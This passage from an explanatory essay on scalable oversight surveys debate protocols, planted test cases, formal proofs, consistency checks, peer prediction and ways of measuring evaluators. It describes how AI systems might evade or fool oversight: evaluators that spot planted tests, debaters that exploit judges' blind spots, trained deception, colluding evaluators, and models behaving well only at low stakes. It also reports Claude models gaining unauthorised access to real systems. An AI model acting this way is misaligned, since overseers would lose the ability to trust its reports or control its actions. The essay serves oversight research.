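| An argument of 1,000 steps that one flaw can ruin | 1 in 1,000 | 3,025 | almost 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an organiser checks for clashes. They assume a less reliable organiser, with c = 0.9, who needs 332 passed checks. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if he made no mistakes, would show whether the schedule meets them all. If he draws a requirement at random in only one round out of five and follows up his suspicions in the others, he needs 1,663 passed checks, because the guarantee relies only on the random ones.

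Several local checks can succeed where one check of the whole claim fails, provided each is much easier to perform. In one example, a person has to verify the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, accepting at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that he does this correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so he might accept up to 6.2 per cent of false claims. With the same total effort he can perform five of Freivalds' checks, each correctly about 99 per cent of the time. He then accepts at most 3.3 per cent of false claims and at least 91.1 per cent of true ones, which meets both targets. Four checks would miss the target for false claims, and six would miss the target for true ones.

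Each local check has to be more reliable than an overall check would, because a true claim must pass all five. An overall check would have met both targets at 95 per cent reliability, but each local check needs nearly 99 per cent. The result also depends on assumptions about mental effort. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of the overall multiplication, the overall check meets both targets too.

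For most real work, c would be hard to establish. A person's average success rate in a trial is not enough, because the bound must hold after every possible conversation. A model could give accurate answers in a form that makes the person more likely to make mistakes, which would be another way of exploiting a blind spot.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated one model questioning another, with widely varying results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 14.9 per cent of its incorrect ones, a D of 0.52. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25.0 per cent of the correct answers and 32.1 per cent of the incorrect ones, so D was slightly negative, although this may be due to chance. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted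 it in 6.1 per cent of runs, or 9.1 per cent if Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model.

These simulations do not estimate c for a human, because no people took part and the verifying model neither performed prescribed checks nor kept a score. The results also cannot show how fatigue affects a person's checking or whether smaller steps make it easier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

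### Letting a rival find the flaw

An inspector who is unlikely to find a single flaw by chance could have an AI critic look for it. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one system writes out its whole argument, a rival system names a step it says is wrong, and the human judges only that step. If the rival finds the one flaw in 1,000 steps, the human can confirm it with a single judgement.

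"Doubly efficient" means that both the human and the honest AI system need only limited effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument. They also prove that the honest system can win with moderate computing power, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

But a rival can also search for the inspector's mistakes. Suppose the inspector wrongly fails 1 per cent of sound steps. If his errors are random, a sound argument survives one challenge 99 per cent of the time. If he always fails the same ten steps out of 1,000, perhaps because he misunderstands a technique they use, a dishonest rival who knows this can name one of them and win every time.

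The protocol allows for people who answer inconsistently. In one example, a system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study it considers flawed. It has to predict what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the rival system objects, human raters judge the study, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction. This shows what people would say about the study, but the three-quarters who agree could still be wrong.

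The final answer also must not be too sensitive to small changes in these shares. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by K, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². The judgements needed can be very numerous even when their number doesn't depend on the argument's length. With the constants in the published protocol, a dispute would need roughly 20 million judgements at K = 1, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this.

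A more basic limitation is that the first system has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. An alternative is recursive debate, in which a system divides its claim into a few smaller claims, its rival picks one to dispute, and the process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim. A dispute about a large change to a program might end with the question of which version of a library is installed.

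### When nobody can locate the flaw

Recursive debate fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Its simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody knew how to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range, and the honest debater can still only guess which claim is false.

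Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to work, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that factorising is much harder than proving that factors exist. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters and judges, where they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has probably assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

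Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones to the judge. They were also long, and a mistake at any of many points could ruin them. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when they contain many flaws. The 59 random checks would have worked without a rival under the same conditions.

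### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rival's task so that it doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward increases with the size of the error. The debate continues with that part, and a human judges the small claim that remains in the last round.

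Suppose the prover defends a false claim by dividing it into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, the rival would pick a true part nine times out of ten. Here the estimator can state that exactly one part is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The part the prover picks will probably be true, but the estimate already accounts for that, so the prover has little error to exploit.

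An honest prover wins because an estimator that denies a true claim must also doubt at least one part of that claim. The prover can keep focusing on a doubted part until the estimator contradicts itself or the human contradicts it. Because the stakes rise each round, the prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

An estimator can also spread its doubt thinly across many steps. If all 1,000 steps of an argument must be correct, it can give each step a 0.1 per cent chance of being the false one and still maintain that the conclusion is wrong. The guarantee for true claims therefore requires stability, which means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small.

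For example, suppose a prover splits a claim into three parts, then splits each part the same way, for six rounds in total, producing 729 small claims. If all three parts must be true at each stage, ρ is 3, and developers might need on the order of 3⁶ = 729 debates to get a useful training signal. If any two parts are enough and all three are true, ρ is 1.5, and they might need only about 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 debates. The method offers little for a proof in which every step must hold, but it could help with conclusions supported by several independent claims.

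The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every smaller question it raises. If the argument is unstable or the prover doesn't know the answers, the protocol may reject a true claim. The guarantee against false claims doesn't need either assumption, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues regard the protocol as erring on the side of safety.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵐ, where m is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular debate. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier error in the main theorem's definition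 of stability.

### What do the protocols assume about the human?

All of these protocols reduce the amount of human judgement, but they make different assumptions about its quality.

| Protocol | Human's role | Assumption about the human's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs | none, since a program does the checking | not applicable |
| Zhang and colleagues' questioning of one model | performs the checks | he performs each check correctly with a probability of at least c |
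| Chen and colleagues' spot checks | supplies judgements that the computation uses | his answers define what is correct, and the result does not depend on a small share of them |
| Doubly-efficient debate | judges the disputed step | his answers define what is correct and are either fixed or vary randomly at a fixed rate, and the AI systems can predict them |
| Prover-estimator debate | judges the last small claim | his judgement is correct |

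Only Zhang and colleagues define the truth separately from the human's judgement, so that the human can be wrong. Both debate papers leave the problem of systematic mistakes to future work. If an inspector consistently misjudges a certain kind of small step, a debater can steer the dispute towards a step of that kind, and the protocol will carry the inspector's mistake into the final verdict.

Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge small steps in an experiment on factored evaluation, in which each person judges one part of a task with very little context. They built short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false better than chance. Those who judged steps did better, and they were more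 likely to find an implausible step in arguments for false claims. But Zhang and colleagues, summarising the experiment, note that judgements of individual steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable. The arguments were simple, so a small step is evidently not always easy to judge, and removing the context may even make it harder.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty in AI safety research. For example, deciding whether a new AI system is safe might involve judging how relevant an experiment on another model is to it. Experts may disagree even about this smaller question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research.

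Even correct judgements of the parts can be hard to combine. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten would mislead whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least 10 per cent. An inspector who judges each study separately might never notice the shared assumption. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can describe such connections because it gives probabilities for combinations of claims, but it does so only for the few claims in a single division.

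## Can work be checked when no inspector knows the right answer?

Debate can narrow a dispute to one small step, but somebody still has to judge that step correctly. If nobody can, the developer can try to do without that judgement by slipping in cases with known answers, demanding a proof that a computer can check, looking for contradictions, comparing evaluators with one another, or waiting to see what happens. All of these methods still require competence, but of a kind that may be easier to find.

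### Cases with known answers

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) asks how to motivate a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else sees what he saw. The 2010 working version opens with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whose job is to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. Ann is too busy to count it herself. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to find out which report will earn his wage.

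In Rahman's formal example, a monitor can look at whether a worker is working or shirking, which costs the monitor 1 in effort. With probability s, the owner secretly asks the worker to shirk. The owner pays the monitor 1/s for correctly reporting shirking, 1/(1 − s) for correctly reporting work, and nothing for a wrong report. A monitor who looks earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the cost of looking. A monitor who always gives the same report without looking also earns 1 on average, so slightly larger payments make looking worthwhile.

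Rahman assumes that a monitor who looks sees the truth. If the monitor instead has a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f, looking earns him h + (1 − f), or 1 + D, where D = h − f. Guessing still earns him 1. The owner must then multiply all the payments by 1/D to make looking worthwhile, and at D = 0 no payment is large enough. Planted cases can make a capable monitor do his work and can expose an incapable one, but they can't improve a monitor's ability to judge.

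Ann never has to count the till, because she knows what she took. Similarly, a programmer who inserts a bug into a sound program knows where it is, even if he could not have found it in somebody else's code. Rahman gives real examples. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

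An organisation can also check work against ordinary cases that a trusted person has judged. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe a system in which students graded each other's assignments. If a teaching assistant had graded the same assignment, the student's reward depended on agreement with the assistant's grade. Otherwise, the reward was fixed. Gao and colleagues report that the system worked well in a large class over three years.

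Rahman's contract requires large rewards when test cases are rare. A monitor who meets one planted case in 1,000 must receive 1,000 for spotting it. The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner asked him to do. Strulovici (2021) shows in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that monitoring is impossible in a chain of self-interested monitors if neighbours can strike private bargains and rewards and punishments are bounded. Two copies of one AI model might not need to communicate to collude, if both can detect the same signs of a planted case.

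Evaluators that can recognise test cases are a problem even if they don't collude. If one case in 50 is a test and an evaluator judges only the tests carefully, it could have a D of 1 on the tests and 0 on the other 98 per cent of its work. OpenAI has a similar concern about models that leave a planted shortcut alone because they recognise the trap. Test cases made from real work, with one small change, are probably harder to spot than ones written from scratch.

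The more basic limit is that somebody has to be able to make the test. Ann knows what missing money looks like, but nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Crude planted errors can make an evaluator look better than it is, as the research proposals with mismatched datasets did for GPT-5.4. A developer could test the evaluator on old work whose flaws were discovered later, provided the evaluator has not read about them. He could also ask a strong AI model to plant subtler errors, but then somebody has to confirm that the changes are errors.

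### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language in which every step follows fixed rules, and a program can then check every step. If one step in 1,000 were flawed, 59 random checks would usually miss it, but the program would find it.

A proof checker can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. The checker is a small piece of verified code, so people have to trust only a little software, however large the proof.

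The proofs can be very large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of his formalisation project, Xena, that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's approach, not the more modern route that Buzzard was formalising. Knowing which route Claude took helps readers understand the proof, but they don't need to know it to be sure that the theorem is true.

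Software can have proofs too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to patch some of them before it could complete the proofs. Similar work used to take experts years. The proof for one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

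A proof of this kind establishes only its formal statement. Anthropic's proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one family of chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs or show that an image library draws the right picture.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the developer wants. Suppose he wants a program that sorts a list of names, and requires only that each name in the output come no later in the alphabet than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a computer will confirm the proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. If he trains an AI system to produce programs with valid proofs, a missing requirement works like an inspector's blind spot, because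 the system can satisfy the formal statement without doing what he wanted.

This task is much easier for some kinds of work than others. A school student can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an expert only needs to check that the formal version and its definitions match it. A complete statement of what it means for a web browser to be secure would be long and hard to check. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that a research proposal is promising or that an AI system is honest.

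### Contradictory answers

An inspector who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even when the answers themselves are unknown. If a model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

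Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Leela's evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A beginner can see that one of the evaluations must be badly wrong, although even a grandmaster might not know which. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for failures instead of drawing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many of the larger failures.

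The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. They also asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. The table shows how often its answers missed the required relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

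| Relation between the answers | Large violations, ordinary instructions | Large violations, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the probability | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| The probabilities of two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it targeted but didn't reduce the others. The increases in the lower rows are small for samples of 104 and 51 sets of questions, so they may be due to chance. Still, a developer who trains a model on a few consistency tests has little reason to assume that it has become more consistent elsewhere, let alone more accurate.

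Passing the tests is weak evidence of competence. A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to every question passes all three tests in the table without knowing anything about the future. An evaluator that approves every proof containing a certain subtle mistake is also consistent. Fluri and colleagues do not claim that a model that passes deserves trust.

Later work applies the same logic to groups of evaluators. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which error rates are logically possible given the judges' answers, allowing that their errors may coincide. Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 proofs, and one passes 90 while the other passes 20. They disagree about at least 70 proofs, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one evaluator must have made 35 or more mistakes. If both pass the same 90 proofs, comparing their answers sets no such minimum,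 even if all 90 proofs are wrong.

Consistency tests require someone who knows which answers have to agree. This is easy for a rotated chessboard but harder for ordinary language. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword many of their questions and then checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some mistakes. For a research proposal, an inspector may be able to say only that changing the font or the author's name shouldn't affect the verdict.

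### Paying evaluators to predict each other

Comparing two evaluators' reports might give both a reason to be honest, even if nobody can check either of them. Rewarding them only for agreement doesn't work. If most proofs are sound, an evaluator that notices a flaw may expect the other to miss it, and can then expect a larger reward for not reporting it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which rewards an evaluator according to how well its report predicts another's.

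The 2004 version of Miller and colleagues' paper has an example with two kinds of product, which applies equally well to two evaluators reading the same proof. Half of all proofs are good, and each evaluator gets a favourable impression of 85 per cent of good proofs and 45 per cent of bad ones, so D is 0.4. The evaluators' errors are independent. An evaluator with a favourable impression should therefore expect the other to have one too with probability 0.71. After an unfavourable impression, the probability that the other's is favourable is lower, at 0.54, but still more than half. Both would therefore always report "good" if they were rewarded simply for agreeing.

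Under peer prediction, the developer turns the first evaluator's report into a forecast. "Good" becomes a forecast that the second evaluator will say "good" with probability 0.71, and "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.54. The first evaluator's score is the logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to what the second evaluator actually said. With this scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. If the second evaluator is honest, the first can expect these scores:

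| First evaluator's impression | Average score for reporting "good" | Average score for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Unfavourable | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The honest report scores higher in both rows. The same is true for the second evaluator if the first is honest, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning neither evaluator can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The developer can add a constant to make the scores positive, or scale them up to make careful reading worth the effort.

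There are other equilibria, however. If both evaluators always report "good" without reading anything, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest evaluators average. Neither would gain by being the first to go back to honest reporting.

Students can see an essay's length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance, without reading the argument. If they all grade on such features, their grades agree. Gao and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the students' reports, without prior information about how impressions are distributed, can guarantee that honest grading always pays everyone at least as well as the alternatives.

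Occasional checks against a trusted grader can help, but Gao and colleagues find that adding peer prediction to them does not. Paying students a fixed amount when no trusted grade exists gives them a stronger reason to be honest, and requires fewer trusted grades, than combining the checks with any of the peer-prediction methods examined in the paper. Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that resembles Calvo and Wellisz's hierarchy. Trusted grades keep the top layer of students honest and peer prediction does the same for each layer below, so this scheme also depends on someone at the top who can recognise good work.

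Shared errors do more damage than coordination because they need no dishonesty. Suppose the first evaluator notices a subtle flaw and is 95 per cent sure that the second will miss it. Its expected score is −0.39 if it reports "good" and −0.62 if it reports "bad", so the method rewards the more competent evaluator for hiding the flaw. Miller and colleagues recognise the general problem, which arises whenever an evaluator has private information about how the other will judge.

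AI evaluators do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

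9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, an unlimited number of similar models would count as only about 2.6 independent ones. These were everyday language questions on which people often disagree, so the figures may differ for proofs or code. Still, given these figures, it is risky to treat agreement between different companies' models as confirmation.

Recent work on language models is more promising. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses full written answers instead of one-word verdicts. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can help the expert predict even other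 models' mistakes, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. Weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. This may be because an expert that can't solve a problem alone has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and scores worse.

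In 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing, where 50 per cent is chance. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. When at least half of the participants were deceptive, one expert model's scores rewarded deception, although a smaller expert model's scores still mostly favoured honesty. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) studies a related method against models that deliberately tamper with their answers.

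These schemes don't require anyone to know the right answer, but whoever uses them needs good reason to believe that the evaluators are mostly honest and don't all make the same mistakes. Establishing that may be as hard as judging the work.

### Waiting for the result

Checking a weather forecast takes no expertise, because anyone can see the next day whether it rained. Some scientific work can also be checked by its outcome. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a protein-design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. A biologist who can't tell from a computer model whether a protein will attach to its target can make the protein and measure whether it does.

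Miller and colleagues point out that even objective outcomes may come too late to motivate the people whose reports they would test. AI developers may also have replaced an evaluator several times before they learn whether its verdicts on a long research project were right.

Some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released, an example Fluri and colleagues give. When an evaluator rejects a design, usually nobody builds it, so later results can show which designs the evaluator wrongly passed but not which it wrongly rejected. The developer could find out by building a random sample of the rejected designs. This is sensible for proteins, where a bad design wastes one laboratory test, but not for AI systems that an evaluator has rejected as dangerous.

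Rare failures also take a long time to show up. If an approved system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody will see a failure in about 3,000 uses. The developer can wait and learn from failures that each spoil a document, but if one failure could cause a catastrophe, he needs to know before the first use whether the system can fail that way. A system might also behave well while the stakes are low, which would make its early record a poor guide to how it behaves when they are high.

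Even a visible outcome needs interpretation. A chess program's victory shows that it played well overall, but not which of its moves were bad. Likewise, if a company adopts a safety measure and no accident follows, someone has to judge whether the measure prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

### Which work can these methods reach?

Each method can miss bad work in a different way, so a developer can often catch more by combining them. For example, planted bugs can reveal that an evaluator is consistently wrong, which a consistency test would miss. The table lists the methods that seem most promising for each kind of work.

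| Work | Most promising methods | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | machine-checked proof | whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem |
| Software that must not crash | machine-checked proof, planted bugs | whether the formal requirements cover every kind of crash that matters |
| Protein design | laboratory results | whether the test measures the property that matters |
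| Forecast for next month | the outcome | whether the event took place |
| Forecast for 2040 | consistency tests, peer prediction | which answers must agree, and whether the forecasters' errors are independent |
| Review of a research proposal | planted flaws, results of similar finished projects | whether the known cases resemble the new one |
| Assessment of whether a new AI system is safe | a different method for each part | which parts matter, and whether together they are enough |

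The methods are strongest on crisp tasks, where experts also judge AI work most reliably. Even there, they extend what people can check, since no human could have read all the proofs for the 123 libraries. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, they cover only some parts of the work. In a safety assessment, a developer could hide a known backdoor in a test model to see whether the evaluator finds it, prove that the software around the model blocks certain actions, and present the same evidence in several orders. But if every evaluator wrongly believes that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour after release, their answers will still be consistent and predict one another well. A planted case could expose the mistake only if someone had already thought of it, and otherwise the developer would find out after the release.

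## How can an inspector's competence be measured?

When an inspector checks work at random, the failure rate depends on both the quality of the work and how well he judges it. If he fails 20 per cent of what he checks, he may have caught all the bad work, missed most of it, or failed a lot of good work by mistake.

Write t for the true share of bad work and q for the share he fails. He fails a share h of the bad work and a share f of the good, so q = th + (1 − t)f. Solving for t gives

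t = (q − f)/(h − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The denominator is D, the inspector's discriminating power. The table applies the formula to an inspector who has checked 400 cases, failed 20 per cent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Hit rate (h) | D | Estimated share of bad work | Margin of error |
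|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 12.5% | ±5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% | ±8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% | ±20 points |

At a hit rate of 0.6, the raw failure rate is correct because the amount of bad work he misses equals the amount of good work he wrongly fails. The margin widens as D shrinks, because the formula divides the chance variation in q by D. It doesn't include uncertainty about h and f. If h and f are both 0.2, he will fail about 20 per cent of the work whether all of it is good or all of it is bad, so more checks can't show which is true.

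Changes in the failure rate over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose the rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent while f stays at 0.1. If h is still 0.6, the share of bad work has halved to 10 per cent. If h has dropped to 0.35 because the remaining errors are harder to spot, the share is still 20 per cent. Training an AI system on the inspector's verdicts can cause such a drop in h, so a developer has to measure h and f on the work the inspector is checking now.

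An organisation can measure the two rates by testing inspectors on planted errors and other cases with known answers, if somebody can produce realistic ones. Without such cases, it may still learn something from the differences between its inspectors.

### Comparing inspectors with one another

In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) used differences between US tax examiners to estimate how much evasion they missed. He had 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985 from a programme of compliance audits, with the name of the examiner for each return. In each year, 43 examiners had at least 15 cases. Some found evasion in 25 per cent of their cases and others in more than 90 per cent.

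His method, detection-controlled estimation, fits two equations jointly. The first uses a taxpayer's characteristics, such as his income, his tax rate and whether he runs a business, to predict how much income he hides. The second gives the fraction of that amount the examiner finds, from none to all, with an average that can differ between examiners. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one finds far more hidden income, the model attributes the difference to the examiners.

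Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of all evasion in both 1982 and 1985. He therefore multiplied detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985 to estimate the total. He gives 90 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 for these multipliers, but one of his tables labels the same margins as standard errors, which would make the intervals wider.

The IRS had reached almost the same total by a different method. In a 1976 study, it had a second group of examiners re-examine some returns using information records that the first group did not have, and they found considerable further evasion. For 1987, the IRS's method put unpaid tax at 84.9 billion dollars and Feinstein's put it at 83.7 billion. Feinstein took this agreement as substantial support for both estimates. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were complete, since both methods would have missed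 income that appeared in no record.

Audit records can show which examiners are better at finding hidden income, but not what share of it each one finds. In an invented example, three examiners audit random samples of the same population and find, on average, 900, 500 and 300 dollars of hidden income per return. If the best examiner finds everything, taxpayers hide an average of 900 dollars per return, and the other two examiners find 56 and 33 per cent of it. If the best examiner finds only half, taxpayers hide an average of 1,800 dollars, and every detection rate is half as high. The audit records are identical in both cases.

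Feinstein shows that in one version of his model the data determine only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate, so frequent evasion with poor detection looks the same as rare evasion with good detection. Other versions separate the two rates only by assuming a particular mathematical form for how they vary. The estimated detection rate of the best examiners ranged from about 75 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on the model. One result also looked wrong. The estimated detection rate was slightly lower for inflated deductions than for hidden income, although inflated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect.

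He also assumed that examiners never report evasion that isn't there, which he says agrees with IRS "folklore". If that assumption is false, the method would rate an examiner who invents evasion as unusually perceptive. The assumption would be hard to defend for AI evaluators. One of them responded to strict instructions by rejecting every research proposal, sound or unsound, and this method would have ranked it as the best inspector available.

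The method cannot reveal an error that every examiner misses. Suppose the taxpayers in the example each hide another 400 dollars in accounts that no examiner can trace. The three examiners' records would not change, so the estimate would stay the same. This is why a correction based on the best examiners did not detect the offshore accounts of top earners. A developer could still use such comparisons to find his weakest evaluators if he assigns cases at random and has some independent check on false alarms.

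A second inspection can reveal what the first missed if it examines different material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

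Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about coverage, but four cases are too few to estimate the hit rate well. An inspector who misses a quarter of incidents would still find all four about 32 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, and a Claude model that reviews the conduct of other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

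### Testing against a better judge

Feinstein suggested that a group of outstanding examiners could work through a set of reference cases, which would show how much other examiners were missing. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI system is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than the best human experts. The supervisors try to get good answers from the system without help from the experts, and the experts then mark the results.

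The 2022 chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues followed this pattern but used questions with established answers instead of live experts. The design can test a method of supervision as well as the person using it. If the supervisors approve too much bad work, the researchers can change the method, for instance by adding a critic, and see whether the experts give better marks.

This gives the experimenter a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Both are measured against the experts' marks, so, as with the TASTE benchmark, a supervisor who shares the experts' mistakes will score higher than one who avoids them.

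In sandwiching, the best available experts can mark the work of non-experts, but nobody more expert is available to mark theirs. A developer can extend the method slightly by having the same experts judge a case in one hour and again in forty hours, then using the slower verdict to mark the faster one. This measures what they miss for lack of time. It doesn't reveal flaws they lack the competence to recognise, because both verdicts will be wrong and will agree.

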